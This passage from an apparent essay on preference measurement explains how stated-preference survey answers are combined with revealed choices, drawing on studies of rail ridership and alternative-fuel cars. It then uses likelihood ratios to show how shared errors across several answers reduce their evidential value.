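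Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, set the method out in full. They give each option a value for real choices and another for stated ones:

V(real) = w·x + a

V(stated) = w·x + b

Here x lists features such as price and travel time, and w says how much each feature matters. The weights w are the same in both formulas. The terms a and b are separate, so that people can, for example, favour trains more in a survey than at the station. The probability of choosing option i is then

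P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The scale μ is 1 for real choices, and the researchers estimate it for stated ones. If stated answers are noisier, μ is below 1, which pulls the probabilities together. When one of two options is better by 1, people choose it 73% of the time if μ is 1, but only 62% of the time if μ is 0.5. Without a separate scale, a researcher would mistake careless answers for weak preferences.

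Morikawa and colleagues used the method on a route with 26 trains a day, four of which had better carriages. Those four cost no more than the others and were always full, so real journeys couldn't show how many people would switch to rail if more trains were like them. They asked passengers to rank train, coach and car, first as things stood and then with hypothetical improvements. They excluded everyone who had no alternative to their usual transport, which left 255 people. The estimated scale was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the stated answers were about as noisy as the real choices.

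The model predicted that 13 trains a day with better carriages would raise rail's share of journeys from 73.5% to 77.4%, while cutting travel time by 10% would add only 0.2 points. It also reproduced the existing shares almost exactly, but the researchers explain that this match follows from how they set the constants, so it doesn't test the model. Testing the first prediction would require adding the trains and better carriages and counting the passengers.

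The weakest point is the assumption that features matter equally in real and stated choices. Real journeys implied that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, stated answers implied about 400, and the combined estimate was 560. In a rough check using the published results, fitting the two sets of data separately improves the log-likelihood by 7.2 with three extra parameters. That would be strong evidence against shared weights (p ≈ 0.003) if all the answers were independent, but they weren't, because coach and car passengers each ranked the options in up to four situations. The stated data also came only from those passengers, while the real choices included train passengers, so the two groups may have valued their time differently.

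Separating means from ends depends heavily on this assumption. If no real choice varies whether vegetables are healthy, the estimate of how much Alice cares about her health comes entirely from her answers. Her real purchases can help correct for how noisy those answers are, but they can't show that she exaggerates this particular reason. Studies of new products have a similar problem. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) combined Californian households' real car choices with their answers about petrol, electric, methanol and natural gas cars. When hardly anyone has bought a type of car, the estimate of its appeal has to come mainly from what people say.

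In *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (2013), the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues used people's stated answers to predict their choices, without assuming that the two have the same structure. Their method collects people's evaluations of the options in many decisions, finds how those evaluations relate to how often people choose each option, and uses the relationship to predict a decision that nobody has yet faced. In a laboratory experiment, it accurately estimated how purchases of various products would respond to price, in conditions where standard methods were very inaccurate or could not be used.

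This is encouraging, because biased answers can still be useful if the bias follows a pattern. However, the pattern has to carry over from the decisions used for learning to the new one. The relationship between ratings and purchases at one price may well hold at another, but assuming it holds in a world where vegetables do nothing for anyone's health is a bigger step. The method also predicts what groups of people will choose without explaining why they choose it.

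### How much is one observation worth?

To see what researchers gain and lose by using answers in place of behaviour, suppose a person is equally likely to be type A or type B. An answer to a question about an imagined change identifies the type correctly 75% of the time, and an observation after a real change does so 95% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for questions about final goals.

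The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence by comparing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Someone of type B is three times as likely as someone of type A to give an answer that points to B (75% against 25%), so that answer has a ratio of 3. An observation that points to B has a ratio of 19 (95% against 5%).

Ratios multiply when errors are independent. Three independent answers that all point to B have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and outweigh one observation. But if one misunderstanding determines all three answers, the second and third add nothing, and the ratio stays at 3. For example, someone who wrongly believes she dislikes vegetables will say so however the question is worded.

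Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that for a fraction c of people, a single error or insight settles all three answers, while everyone else gives independent ones. If all three answers point to B, the ratio is

[0.75c + 0.75³(1 − c)] / [0.25c + 0.25³(1 − c)]

| People whose three answers stand or fall together | Likelihood ratio | Probability of type B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 96% |
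| 3% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 12 | 92% |
| 50% | 4.4 | 82% |
| All | 3 | 75% |

If even 3% of people answer this way, three answers provide no more evidence than one observation. Asking more questions weakens the evidence here. With c at 10%, ten unanimous answers have a ratio of only 5, because such agreement would be rare among independent answers and therefore suggests a common cause.

Observations can share errors too. If Alice eats vegetables out of habit, watching her for three evenings instead of one adds very little. Combining evidence with different weaknesses is better. One answer and one observation whose errors are independent have a joint ratio of 3 × 19 = 57, while three observations that share an error still have a ratio of 19.

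Researchers could use a few real changes to find out how serious the shared error is. They would ask everyone three questions about a change that can be made in practice, pick 20 people at random, make the change for them and see what they do. They would then count the people whose behaviour contradicts all three answers. Allowing for the 5% of observations that are themselves wrong, they should expect about 0.7 such cases among the 20 if the errors in the answers are independent, and about 5.5 if the errors are entirely shared. Four or more would be strong evidence of a shared error.

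Twenty real changes would be too few to detect a small common error. If 10% of people gave answers that were either all right or all wrong, the expected number of cases would be 1.2 instead of 0.7, and these are too close to tell apart. Yet that much sharing would cut the ratio from 27 to 12. Researchers would need hundreds of real changes to measure the error, or questions different enough to make it unlikely. They would also learn about the error only for changes they can make.
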